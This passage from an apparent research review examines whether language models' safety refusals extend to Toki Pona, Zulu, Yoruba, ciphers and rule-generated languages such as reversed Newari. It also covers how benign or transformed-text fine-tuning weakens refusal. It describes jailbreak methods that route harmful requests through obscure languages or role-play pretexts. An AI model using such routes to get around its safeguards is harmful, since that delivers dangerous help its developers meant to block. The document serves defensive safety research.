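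| Model | English | Cipher | Yoruba | Zulu | Toki Pona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 / 0.0 | 96.2 / 2.9 | 41.0 / 12.4 | 50.5 / 3.8 | 15.2 / 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.1 / 2.9 | no output | 85.7 / 41.9 | 87.6 / 26.7 | 54.3 / 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.1 / 1.9 | no output | 93.3 / 10.5 | 92.4 / 7.6 | 33.3 / 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 / 1.9 | 100.0 / 1.9 | 97.1 / 21.0 | 99.0 / 18.1 | 72.4 / 56.2 |
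| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100.0 / 1.0 | 68.6 / 6.7 | 72.4 / 47.6 | 86.7 / 15.2 | 24.8 / 9.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.0 / 0.0 | 81.0 / 52.4 | 79.0 / 31.4 | 41.0 / 28.6 |

All six models understood nearly every English request and almost never gave harmful help. Every model understood fewer requests in Toki Pona, but their attack success rates ranged from 2.9% to 56.2%.

### One attack success rate with two meanings

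GPT-4o had an ASR of 2.9% (3 harmful answers out of 105) in both Toki Pona and the cipher. It understood 101 of the cipher requests and still withheld help with nearly all of them. In Toki Pona it understood only 16, so its low ASR there is little evidence that its safety training carried over.

A natural next step is to ask how often a model gave harmful help with the requests it understood:

P(harmful | understood) = P(harmful and understood) / P(understood)

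If every harmful answer also counts as understood, the numerator of this fraction equals the ASR, and the fraction is ASR / UR. However, a model might translate a harmful request and add useful instructions, which the judge would label harmful but not understood. Only 17 of the 6,300 responses in the main experiments were harmful without counting as understood. Such cases make the numerator smaller than the ASR, so ASR / UR is an upper limit on the fraction.

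For GPT-4o, the limit is 3% (3/101) in the cipher and 19% (3/16) in Toki Pona. The Toki Pona figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 16 understood requests. Chance alone would allow a true rate from about 4% to 46%, and a single exception among the three harmful answers would lower the estimate to 13%.

The result for Gemini 3 Flash is much firmer. The model gave harmful help with 59 of the 105 Toki Pona requests and understood 76, so it gave harmful help with at most 78% of the requests it understood, compared with 2% in English. Even if all 17 exceptions came from this set of responses, which is very unlikely, the Toki Pona rate would still be 55%.

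A model may respond harmlessly to a harmful request because it refuses or because it does not understand, and the share of each can vary with model size. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined how models responded to harmful requests when they had not called a tool, such as a web search. It labelled refusals separately from replies in which a model said it could not read the language. For a model with 3 billion parameters, about three-quarters of the responses were misunderstandings or statements that it could not read the language, and about a fifth were refusals. For two models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, about 97% were refusals.

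### Toki Pona compared with Zulu and Yoruba

Zulu and Yoruba are low-resource natural languages with millions of speakers and ordinary vocabularies. The next table gives ASR / UR percentages for these languages and Toki Pona, calculated from Jiang and colleagues' results.

| Model | Toki Pona | Zulu | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 8 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74 | 30 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40 | 8 | 11 |
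| Gemini 3 Flash | 78 | 18 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38 | 18 | 66 |
| Qwen3-Max | 70 | 40 | 65 |

DeepSeek V3.2 had a lower attack success rate (ASR) in Toki Pona (9.5%) than in Zulu (15.2%), but the ASR alone is misleading because the model understood far fewer of the Toki Pona requests. It gave harmful help with up to 10 of the 26 requests it understood in Toki Pona, and up to 16 of the 91 it understood in Zulu.

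Claude Opus 4.5 refused well in both natural languages, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 10.5% or less. It understood more than 92% of the requests in each. Qwen3-Max understood 81% of the Yoruba requests and gave harmful help with 52% of all Yoruba requests. Both models understood most of the requests, so differences in understanding cannot explain the gap. Safety training appears to have carried over to Yoruba much better in Opus than in Qwen3-Max.

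Comparisons between languages are less reliable than comparisons between models in the same language, because the rules for scoring UR differ by language. If a model answers a clear English request with "I can't help with that", the judge counts the request as understood. In Toki Pona, Zulu and Yoruba, a refusal counts as understood only if it names the task. A model may therefore lower its UR by refusing a Yoruba request that it understood, if it doesn't name the task.

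This rule also raises ASR / UR. As a hypothetical example, if GPT-4o understood 30 of the 89 Toki Pona requests counted as not understood, and plainly refused each one, its ASR / UR would be 3 out of 46, or about 7%, instead of 19%.

A check on the Zulu and Yoruba results suggests that the rule matters for GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues translated the responses into English with Google Translate and had the judge relabel them under the English rules. The share of requests that GPT-4o appeared to recognise rose from 51% to 96% in Zulu and from 42% to 91% in Yoruba. Many of its responses were probably plain refusals, so its low UR in these languages is not good evidence of poor understanding.

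For the other five models, recognition fell in both languages, by as much as 27 points. Their attack success rate (ASR) also fell, from 41.9% to 14.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Yoruba. Translation may have removed useful details from harmful answers, or the judge may have overestimated the harm when scoring the Yoruba text directly. The check changed both the language and the judge's instructions, so it cannot separate these explanations. Without independent labels from Yoruba speakers, the exact rates in Yoruba are doubtful.

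### What human readers found in the Toki Pona responses

Two of the researchers independently labelled all the Toki Pona responses. They usually labelled fewer responses harmful than the judge did. The table gives the ASR in percent according to the judge, then the share of responses that both researchers labelled harmful and the share that at least one did.

| Model | Judge | Both readers | At least one reader |
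|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 18.1 | 35.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2 | 25.7 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.5 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 28.6 | 4.8 | 19.0 |

Gemini's 56.2% is therefore probably too high. But even the strictest count, 25.7%, is far above its English rate of 1.9%, so the main finding still holds. The evidence for Qwen3-Max is weaker, because both readers found harmful help in only 4.8% of its responses.

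The readers disagreed more about whether the models had understood the requests. One thought Qwen3-Max had understood 24.8% of them, the other thought 6.7%, and the judge's figure was 41.0%. Cohen's kappa for the two readers' UR labels ranged from 0.29 to 0.63 across the six models. In a language this vague, people can reasonably disagree about what a request means, and so about whether a model understood it.

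Models often treated Toki Pona requests as text to translate or analyse. The judge found that the model had identified the task while translating or analysing it in at least 293 of the 630 responses, but both readers found this in only 39 of those. The judge also received the original English task, which may have helped it detect a harmful meaning in a vague translation.

GPT-4o's low understanding of Toki Pona is better supported, because the readers put its UR at 21.0% and 13.3%, close to the judge's 15.2%. The readers did not label the cipher responses, so the comparison between Toki Pona and the cipher still depends partly on the judge.

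### Esperanto gives nearly the same results as English

The same six models refused almost as reliably in Esperanto as in English. The judge found that they recognised 96% to 100% of the tasks, and their ASR ranged from 0% to 1.9%, at most two harmful answers out of 105. Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest ASR in Toki Pona, gave one harmful answer in Esperanto.

The study reports only recognition for Esperanto, a measure that doesn't require the model to treat the task as the one it should answer. But at most 2.9% of any model's responses changed the task or treated the prompt as a language exercise, so UR must have been at least 94% for every model. The Esperanto rules, like the English ones, count plain refusals as recognition, which may make understanding look better than it would under the Toki Pona rules. This doesn't affect the ASR.

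All six models had a lower ASR in the constructed language Esperanto than in the natural languages Zulu or Yoruba. The fact that Toki Pona is constructed is therefore not enough to explain its results.

Esperanto also has more text than Toki Pona, looks more like widely used European languages and can express a request more precisely, but the comparison does not show which of these other differences matters. A test in Interlingua, a constructed language based mainly on Romance languages, could help separate the effects of the first two. Jeong and colleagues found only about 102,000 sentence pairs for Interlingua, about 200 times fewer than for Esperanto, yet the untrained Qwen3.5-9B translated it into English slightly better (68.3 compared with 60.5). If models also refused reliably in Interlingua, resemblance to familiar languages would probably matter more than the amount of text.

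### Making the requests clearer

To test how much Toki Pona's vagueness mattered, Jiang and colleagues translated each request back into English in three ways, without restoring details lost in the translation into Toki Pona.

The first version corrects the grammar but stays as vague as the Toki Pona. The second makes clear who does what. The third reads as a natural request and states the purpose as far as the Toki Pona supports it. In a published example about corruption, the first two versions describe giving money to an official to get something, and only the third uses the word "bribe".

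The table gives the understanding rate in percent for the Toki Pona requests and the three English versions.

| Model | Toki Pona | Vague English | Roles made clear | Natural request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.2 | 66.7 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 78.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3 | 52.4 | 75.2 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 | 70.5 | 91.4 | 94.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.8 | 82.9 | 95.2 | 98.1 |
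| Qwen3-Max | 41.0 | 83.8 | 95.2 | 99.0 |

UR was 15 to 41 points higher for the natural request than for the vague English. The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance for any model. For GPT-4o, 34 requests went from not understood to understood, and none went the other way.

The first two columns suggest that models had trouble with Toki Pona for different reasons. Sonnet and Gemini did about as well in Toki Pona as in equally vague English, so vagueness seems to have been their main problem. GPT-4o and DeepSeek did more than 50 points better in the vague English, so they probably knew Toki Pona poorly. The difference in label rules may explain some of that gap. Human readers also gave Gemini a much lower UR in Toki Pona than the judge did.

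The ASR did not follow UR, and as the English versions became clearer, it moved in different directions for different models. If poor understanding alone had prevented harmful answers, the ASR should have risen for all six models. Clearer wording can make a request easier to refuse as well as easier to carry out, since a word such as "bribe" is more likely to resemble examples from safety training. The experiment changed wording and understanding together, so it cannot measure the effect of understanding alone.

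The researchers also wrote clearer versions in Toki Pona itself, this time using the original English tasks as a guide. The ASR again moved in different directions, rising from 9.5% to 18.1% for DeepSeek and falling from 40.0% to 27.6% for Sonnet. According to the judge, GPT-4o now recognised 78% of the tasks, but 86% of its responses still neither helped with the task nor refused it.

In another experiment, the researchers placed the Toki Pona requests inside role-plays and similar pretexts, and counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts produced harmful help. GPT-4o's attack success rate rose to 52.4% by the judge's labels and 17.1% by those of human reviewers, who labelled one selected response per task. Both rates are well above the 2.9% for direct requests, so the 2.9% figure does not mean that GPT-4o is safe in Toki Pona. However, allowing five attempts would raise the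 rate in any language, and the study has no matching English results to show how much Toki Pona contributed.

### Outputs that companies block

For some requests, the company's system blocked the output or the response was empty. Jiang and colleagues count these cases as neither understood nor harmful but keep them in the total, so blocking lowers both UR and ASR.

The two Claude models produced no usable output for any of the 105 cipher requests. The usual count would give them an ASR of 0%, but that figure would not show how the models themselves respond to the cipher.

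Partial blocking is easier to overlook. When the researchers rewrote the tasks in the notation of formal logic, 40% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs were blocked or empty. Among the 63 that remained, the model understood 61 and gave harmful help in 19, or 30%. Across all outputs, the UR was 58.1% and the ASR was 18.1%, so the blocking could be mistaken for only moderate understanding. The overall ASR describes the protection that a user of the product would meet, while the 30% is closer to the behaviour of the model, although the blocked requests may have been the more harmful ones.

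Blocked or empty outputs were rare in Toki Pona. Opus had the highest share, at 4.8%, and four of the six models had none. Filters may have stopped every cipher request to the Claude models, but they let nearly all the Toki Pona requests through, so the low understanding rates in Toki Pona come almost entirely from the models' own responses.

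## Fine-tuning on a new or reversed language with harmless data

Some models understood little Toki Pona, probably in part because they had seen little of it in pretraining. Developers can teach a model a new language by training it further on text in that language, usually harmless text such as web pages or translated questions and answers. If the model has already had safety training, this raises the question of whether it will refuse harmful requests in the new language and still refuse them in English.

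Further training can weaken refusal even when it involves no new language. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) fine-tuned three models on Dolly, a set of ordinary English instructions and answers. The models' answers to harmful requests then averaged 0.20 to 0.30 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, a substantial increase. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on GSM8K mathematics problems also weakened refusal, although harmful data weakened it more. An experiment with a new language therefore has to separate the effect of the language from the effect of further training.

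### Teaching a finished model a new language

Continuing pretraining on plain text takes the least work of any way to add a language, because nobody has to write instructions and answers in that language. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) did this with two sizes of the OLMo 2 chat model in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. They trained separate copies on Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, with 200 million tokens per language.

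Plain text has no turns between a user and an assistant, so this training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. When the researchers updated all the weights, the smaller model's scores on English conversation and instruction tests fell by 34% on average. The drop was only 6% when they froze the half of each weight matrix that contributed most when the model processed English instructions. This method also did better than the alternatives on English safety tests. The researchers tested safety only in English, not in Hausa or Igbo.

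In an earlier paper, *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) did test safety in the new languages, including Burmese, Sinhala and Telugu. They blended the trained model's weights with those of the original chat model to recover abilities lost in training. The blended models did better than the originals on the translated safety tests, but these tests measured truthfulness and toxicity, not refusal.

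*Chat Vector* (2023) reversed the order, teaching a pretrained model the language first and adding the chat training afterwards:

new weights = weights after language training + (chat model − pretrained model)

The term in brackets is the change that chat training, which included safety training, made to another copy of the model. Adding it improved safety in the new language on insults, discrimination, crime and privacy, but made little difference on physical harm, mental health and ethics. The resulting models sometimes replied in English. This is modest evidence that safety training can extend to a language the model learned separately.

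### The same harmless data in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested refusal directly. They generated 1,000 harmless English questions and answers, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned separate copies of six models on each language. The models were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and all officially supported the nine languages.

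The researchers then sent each copy 440 harmful requests in English and the same requests in its training language, in translations that native speakers had corrected. They measured compliance, the share of requests the model agreed to carry out, so lower is better. The table shows the results in percent, averaged over three training runs, for the smallest models in three of the training languages.

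| Model | Trained on | English requests, before | English requests, after | Requests in training language, before | Requests in training language, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 | 38.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.8 |
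| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 | 69.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 4.8 |

The copies trained on English show how much of the change comes from further training of any kind. In Gemma, compliance with English requests rose by 35 points after training on English and by 47 after training on Hindi, so most of the damage did not depend on the language. In Llama, it rose by only 4 points after training on English but by 15 or 16 after training on Portuguese or Hindi, so testing only the English-trained copy would have missed most of the risk.

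After training on Hindi, Llama became less safe in English but appeared safer in Hindi, where its compliance with harmful requests fell from 23.0% to 13.7%. The fall may reflect damage to its ability in Hindi rather than better refusal. With a gentler training setting, compliance rose slightly in Hindi, to 25.3%, and still rose in English, to 43.0%. Qwen3-0.6B also appeared safer after training, but it answered fewer harmless requests too, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that its general ability had collapsed.

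The larger models changed less than the small ones, and in different ways. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed in English after training on English, and it generally refused more English requests after training on other languages. But its compliance in the training languages rose sharply. After training on Portuguese, for example, it complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as before. Llama-3.2-3B complied more in English whichever language it was trained on. In a smaller test with Llama-3.1-8B, English compliance rose more after training on English than on Hindi, the opposite of the result for the smallest Llama.

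Hawkins and colleagues also conclude that training on other languages usually amplifies the effect of training on English. This conclusion depends partly on measuring the effect as a ratio. Gemma-3-1B's compliance in Hindi rose 2.5-fold after training on Hindi, compared with 2.2-fold in English after training on English, but the Hindi increase was smaller in percentage points (25 compared with 35). Models usually had lower compliance rates outside English before training, so the same percentage-point increase produces a larger ratio.

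### Refusal can change while general ability does not

Developers who adapt a model would normally check that it has kept its general ability. Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relationship between compliance with harmful requests and scores on a shortened version of the MMLU knowledge test. In Gemma-3-1B, compliance and scores tended to rise together, while in Llama-3.2-1B compliance rose as scores fell. Gemma-3-1B also answered harmless requests about as often as before, so its increase in harmful compliance was not part of a general increase in how often it answered.

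These results are good evidence that a stable knowledge score does not mean a model still refuses harmful requests. They are weaker evidence about ability in the training language, because the knowledge test was in English. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text in each language, and only training on Irish changed this consistently. Of the Irish training examples that reviewers checked, 17% were inaccurate translations, compared with 2% or less in the other languages. The models therefore probably learned little new language, and the experiment mainly shows the effects of fine-tuning a model in a language it already knows.

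Changes in the models' hidden states were also a poor predictor of changes in refusal. The researchers measured how far training moved the direction from ordinary to harmful prompts in those states. English training moved it furthest in five of the six models, but the English-trained copies of those models often stayed closest to their original compliance rate.

### Loss of refusal can spread between languages

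In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) had already found that deliberately training a model on harmful answers in one language can also make it less safe in others. Training Qwen-2-7B this way in English raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 51% in English, from 0% to 49% in Chinese and from 9% to 40% in Bengali. The models kept their general knowledge in several languages.

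Poppi and colleagues then identified the 20% of weights that mattered most to this change in each language. After the English training, the English and Chinese sets overlapped by 71%. Randomly chosen sets overlapped by 20%, and the English set overlapped by 36% with a set based on harmless instructions. Like the shared neurons that Miao and colleagues found, this overlap suggests that languages share some of the mechanism for refusal. But harmful examples directly teach a model to comply, so these results do not show that harmless text would cause the same damage.

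Another of their measurements suggests that fine-tuning on a new language need not make a model less safe. They tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that volunteers had fine-tuned on Turkish instructions. It gave harmful answers to 2.9% of requests in Turkish and 0.9% in English, compared with 1.3% in English for the original Llama. Llama may already have known some Turkish, and the Turkish data may have included refusals, so this case does not show what happens with an unfamiliar language.

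### Newari and reversed Newari

In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on Newari, a language new to the model. Newari has few speakers in Nepal and very little text online, so they machine-translated about 52,000 harmless instructions and answers into it. They also fine-tuned a model on a rule-generated language, English text with its letters replaced.

Newari uses the same script as Hindi and Nepali and shares vocabulary with both. A model that knows Hindi can therefore recognise some Newari words, and refusals learned in other languages might carry over through them. To remove this overlap, the researchers made a second training set by reversing the letters of each Newari word, as if "water" became "retaw" in English. This keeps the content the same but removes the shared words and parts of words. They also replaced the digits with symbols, because the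 model would have found digits familiar. In preliminary tests, the original model recognised neither Newari nor the reversed version.

They then sent each trained model 100 harmful requests in English and the same requests in its new language. GPT-4o judged the answers after translation into English.

| Trained on | Asked in | Unsafe | Safe | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newari | English | 32 | 61 | 7 |
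| Newari | Newari | 44 | 53 | 3 |
| Reversed Newari | English | 28 | 46 | 26 |
| Reversed Newari | Reversed Newari | 65 | 34 | 1 |

The model trained on reversed Newari gave 21 more unsafe answers in its new language than the model trained on ordinary Newari. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.44 × 0.56 / 100 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 100) ≈ 0.069

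The 95% confidence interval for the 21-point difference is therefore about 7.5 to 34.5 points. The difference is unlikely to come from the choice of requests alone, but its size is very uncertain. The same method gives an interval of about −1 to 25 points for the 12-point gap between Newari and English in the first model, so that gap is much weaker evidence.

The interval also doesn't account for variation between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tuned five models in the same way and measured how much their harmfulness scores varied because of randomness in training. Upadhayay and Behzadan report only one model per language, so some of the 21 points could come from this variation.

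A second test in the same paper had the opposite result. On 51 different harmful questions, the Newari model gave 36 unsafe answers and the reversed-Newari model gave only 14. In this test, the judge saw only the first 100 tokens of each answer. If reversed text needs more tokens per word, many of these excerpts may have ended before anything harmful appeared. This could explain the result, but Upadhayay and Behzadan did not check it. The evidence that reversed Newari is less safe than ordinary Newari is therefore weak.

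Training on reversed Newari may also have affected English differently from training on ordinary Newari. The number of unsafe English answers was about the same after both, but the judge rated 26 answers neutral (neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe) after reversed Newari, compared with 7 after ordinary Newari. Excluding neutral answers, 38% were unsafe after reversed Newari and 34% after ordinary Newari. The low count of 28 unsafe answers after reversed Newari is therefore not good evidence that this model kept its English refusals better.

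The paper gives no results for the original model on these requests. The closest figure is the 1.3% that Poppi and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B in English, on a different test. Rates of 28% and 32% are so much higher that both models probably lost some of their English refusals, but the size of the loss is unknown.

The paper calls the base model "Llama-3-7B", but Meta did not release Llama 3 in that size, so it probably means the 8B version. It also names an OpenAI model inconsistently in a further experiment, and its table of results for Claude contradicts the text. The figures for the OpenAI model and Claude are too doubtful to use.

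### Forgetting or failure to extend

Fine-tuning on harmless data in a new language could lead to unsafe answers in two ways, which can occur together. The model might forget some of its safety training, in which case it should become less safe in English too. Or it might still refuse in English but learn to answer questions in the new language, such as Newari, without learning to refuse in it.

Lemofouet and colleagues favour the first explanation in their review. They take the Newari result to suggest that learning a new language can interfere with existing safety training, but they cite no other study to support this. The high rate of unsafe answers in English fits their view. However, forgetting alone would not explain why the model trained on reversed Newari gave 65 unsafe answers in that language and only 28 in English. This 37-point gap is much larger than chance would explain, and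 suggests that refusals also failed to extend to reversed Newari.

Hawkins and colleagues' results fit forgetting better than a failure of refusals to extend to the training language, at least for the smallest Gemma and Llama. After training on Portuguese, Llama-3.2-1B's compliance rose by 15 points in English and 13 in Portuguese. If refusals had only failed to extend to Portuguese, the English rate should have stayed the same. Gemma-3-4B's results are closer to a failure to extend, since it generally became safer in English and less safe in its training language. But these models already knew the languages and refused in them to some degree before the training, so this is not a test of extending refusal to an entirely new language.

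The Newari experiment needed at least two more measurements to separate the explanations. Testing the original model in English would have shown how many refusals the later training removed. Training another copy on the same 52,000 examples in English would have shown how much of that loss came from further training of any kind. If the English-trained copy had lost as many English refusals as the Newari-trained one, learning a new language would not have been the cause. Testing the original model in Newari would have helped less, because that model could not read the language.

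The researchers could also train another copy of the model on the harmless Newari examples with some English refusals mixed in. If this restored refusal in English but not in Newari, the remaining problem would be that refusal does not extend from English to Newari. If it restored refusal in both languages, forgetting would be the more likely explanation. The researchers would also have to measure over-refusal in Newari.

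Neither Hawkins and colleagues nor Upadhayay and Behzadan mixed refusals into the harmless data. Broader research on preserving safety training gives mixed evidence on how well this would work. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) treats the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning as forgetting and describes adding safety examples as a promising remedy. Because good examples are expensive, it looks for the ones that help most. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that adding safety examples does not reliably preserve refusals through later fine-tuning. It attributes this to refusals worded almost identically for very different requests, which a model learns and loses easily. Refusal lasted longer when the model was trained on more varied refusals that responded to the content of each request.

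In the closest multilingual study, Neuwinger and colleagues included refusals in their training data for 44 languages. Olmo still gave more harmful answers in Amharic after this training, so mixing in refusals may not be enough when a model is still learning the language.

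## Experiments with languages generated by a rule

Reversed Newari is a simple rule-generated language because reversing each word again recovers the original text. Other researchers have generated languages directly from English, which makes it easier to tell whether a model has forgotten its refusals or failed to extend them to the new language.

### Why researchers generate languages

Natural languages differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to attribute a difference between two of them to one cause. Researchers therefore make artificial languages that differ in only a few respects. According to *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (2026), they either alter existing text by rule or write a grammar and generate sentences from it. A grammar gives more control, but the generated sentences may lack much of what real text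 contains. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026) used grammars to generate 192 languages with different combinations of word order.

A safety test needs realistic requests and answers, so altering existing text suits it better. A program changes English text by a fixed rule T, and the inverse rule T⁻¹ undoes the change exactly:

T⁻¹(T(x)) = x, for every text x

Generating a language by a rule avoids several problems with tests in natural languages. The new language does not appear in any model's pretraining data, unless the rule is a familiar code. The request also keeps its exact meaning, whereas the Malay translators in the joint exercise changed "forge" to "copy". The program can also convert the model's answers back into English, so the judge model doesn't have to process Yoruba or Toki Pona.

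A model may not understand text produced by a rule, even if the rule is invertible. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) replaced words in English text with other words, so that "school" might always become "apple". Because the replacement is consistent, a model could in principle work it out from enough examples, but until then it may take "apple" to mean the fruit. Two 2024 studies cited in *ConlangBench* suggest that models struggle to learn language structures that people could not learn. A rule that scrambles word order might therefore make a language hard to learn for reasons unrelated to safety, while a rule that replaces letters leaves the grammar intact.

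### Learning a generated language from a dictionary

The method is also useful for studying ordinary language learning. *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model can learn an unseen language from material in the prompt, such as a dictionary. Real unseen languages rarely have good test sets, and few researchers can read them. *RASHID* instead disguises ten well-resourced languages, including French, Turkish, Hindi and Vietnamese, by exchanging letters within each alphabet. Each disguised language has an invented name. French, for example, becomes "Gerestal", which has all the dictionaries and test sets of French.

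GPT-5.1 produced unrelated text when given only a text in one of these languages and a request to translate it. The researchers then added, step by step, word meanings, three example translations, grammatical notes on each word, and a short description of the language's word order. They had a language model list the errors in each translation and assign it up to 25 penalty points. Even with all the material, only 11.9% of translations into English and 1% of translations into the new languages avoided the maximum penalty.

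A near-complete dictionary helped most with translation into English. Going through a related language, such as Hindi for disguised Marathi, helped with translation out of English by improving the word order. In multiple-choice tests, GPT-5.1 did best when it translated the question into English before answering. Bafna and colleagues still judged the translations too poor for practical use.

The study included no harmful requests, but it shows why researchers testing safety in a generated language first have to teach the model the language, then check that it can use it. A model that understands so little will almost certainly have a low attack success rate (ASR), as GPT-4o did in Toki Pona.

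### Three conditions on the rule

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, designed their study around such a check. They set three conditions on the rule that transforms the text:

- It must be invertible, so that no information is lost.
- The result must look unlike ordinary language or a well-known code.
- The rule must be simple and work the same way everywhere, so that reading the text is not a puzzle in itself.

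The main rule replaces each letter with another. The researchers taught it to some models by fine-tuning and to others with examples in the prompt. They measured accuracy on ordinary questions and attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests, each in plain English and in transformed text, to compare how much accuracy and ASR changed between the two. If refusal depended on meaning alone, a model that answered questions about as well in transformed text as in English should also refuse harmful requests about as well.

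Each test had 100 items, and most results are averages over three runs. The harmful requests came from AdvBench. An answer counted as harmful only if two judge models, reading it in English, both rated it at least 3 out of 5 for harm. A human reader agreed with 96 of 100 of these labels for one model.

### A model trained only on harmless text

The clearest evidence comes from a version of Llama3-8B that the researchers fine-tuned only on harmless transformed text. The table gives the model's results in percent before and after this training. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

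| Test | Before, plain English | Before, transformed | After, plain English | After, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy | 50.7 | 0.0 | 42.3 | 41.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, accuracy | 84.3 | 0.0 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 77.7 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 64.3 |
| AdvBench, ASR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 40.3 |

Before the training, the model could not use transformed text, so it gave harmful help with none of the transformed requests. Afterwards, it answered questions about as well in transformed text as in English, but gave harmful help with 40.3% of the transformed requests and only 1.7% of the English ones. The training also reduced the model's general ability, lowering its English MMLU score by 8 points, but this loss affected both forms of text equally.

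Refusal in transformed text may have been even rarer than the attack success rate (ASR) suggests. In one run, Li and colleagues sorted answers to transformed harmful requests into hand-defined categories: 41% were compliant, 10% were refusals and 49% were unclear. Four in five of the clear answers were therefore compliant.

The English result differs from several findings in the previous section, where fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusal in English too. One possible reason is that every training prompt here was in transformed text, so the training had little effect on how the model responded to ordinary English requests.

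Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to compare with ASR because choosing an answer is a different task from writing instructions. The researchers therefore rewrote the 100 AdvBench requests as harmless ones with the same structure, such as changing a request for an article on trafficking endangered species to one on protecting them. They tried these on models whose training had included some harmful examples. Llama3-8B answered 91.7% of the harmless requests properly in English and 87.3% in transformed text, while its ASR rose from 3.7% to 67.7%. The question format therefore does not explain the gap.

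### Refusals taught in English did not carry over

The Newari experiment left open whether mixing English refusals into the training data would restore refusal in the new language. Li and colleagues tested this with their generated language by adding refusals to the harmless training data for Llama3-8B, in English for one copy and in transformed text for another.

| Training data | ASR, plain English | ASR, transformed |
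|---|---|---|
| Harmless text only | 1.7 | 40.3 |
| With refusals in English | 1.7 | 38.3 |
| With refusals in transformed text | 1.0 | 8.3 |

Training the model on English refusals barely reduced its failures to refuse in transformed text, whereas training it on the same refusals written in transformed text eliminated most of them. The model refused in English throughout, so the failures came from its refusals not extending to the new language rather than from forgetting.

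Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same after the refusals were added. But the study does not report how the retrained model responded to harmless requests worded like harmful ones, so some of the fall to 8.3% could come from over-refusal. It also tested refusal only in the same transformed text used in training, so it does not show whether refusals learned under one rule would work under a slightly different one. This matters to a developer because anyone can invent another rule.

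### Writing the request out in English first

Another difference between the tests in the main experiment might have exaggerated the gap. The model had to write out the transformed question in plain English before answering in the accuracy tests, but not before responding to harmful requests. Li and colleagues repeated the harmless-only training with the same procedure for both kinds of prompt. The table gives the ASR in percent.

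| Model and procedure | Plain English | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, main experiment | 1.7 | 40.3 |
| Llama3-8B, never writes out the prompt | 2.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama3-8B, always writes out the prompt | 2.3 | 14.3 |
| Gemma-7B, main experiment | 17.3 | 49.3 |
| Gemma-7B, never writes out the prompt | 18.3 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-7B, always writes out the prompt | 17.7 | 20.7 |

The gap remained when the models never wrote out the prompt in English, so the difference in procedure did not cause it. When they always wrote it out, the gap almost disappeared for Gemma and shrank by about two-thirds for Llama. The models could evidently recover the request well enough to refuse it, but usually refused only after writing it out in English.

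Li and colleagues keep the original procedure for their main results because a model that has just written out a request in English is no longer being tested on transformed text. But the result also suggests a possible safeguard for developers, similar to the self-distillation method, in which the teacher refused more reliably when it had an English version of a Bengali request.

### Why the headline figures are higher

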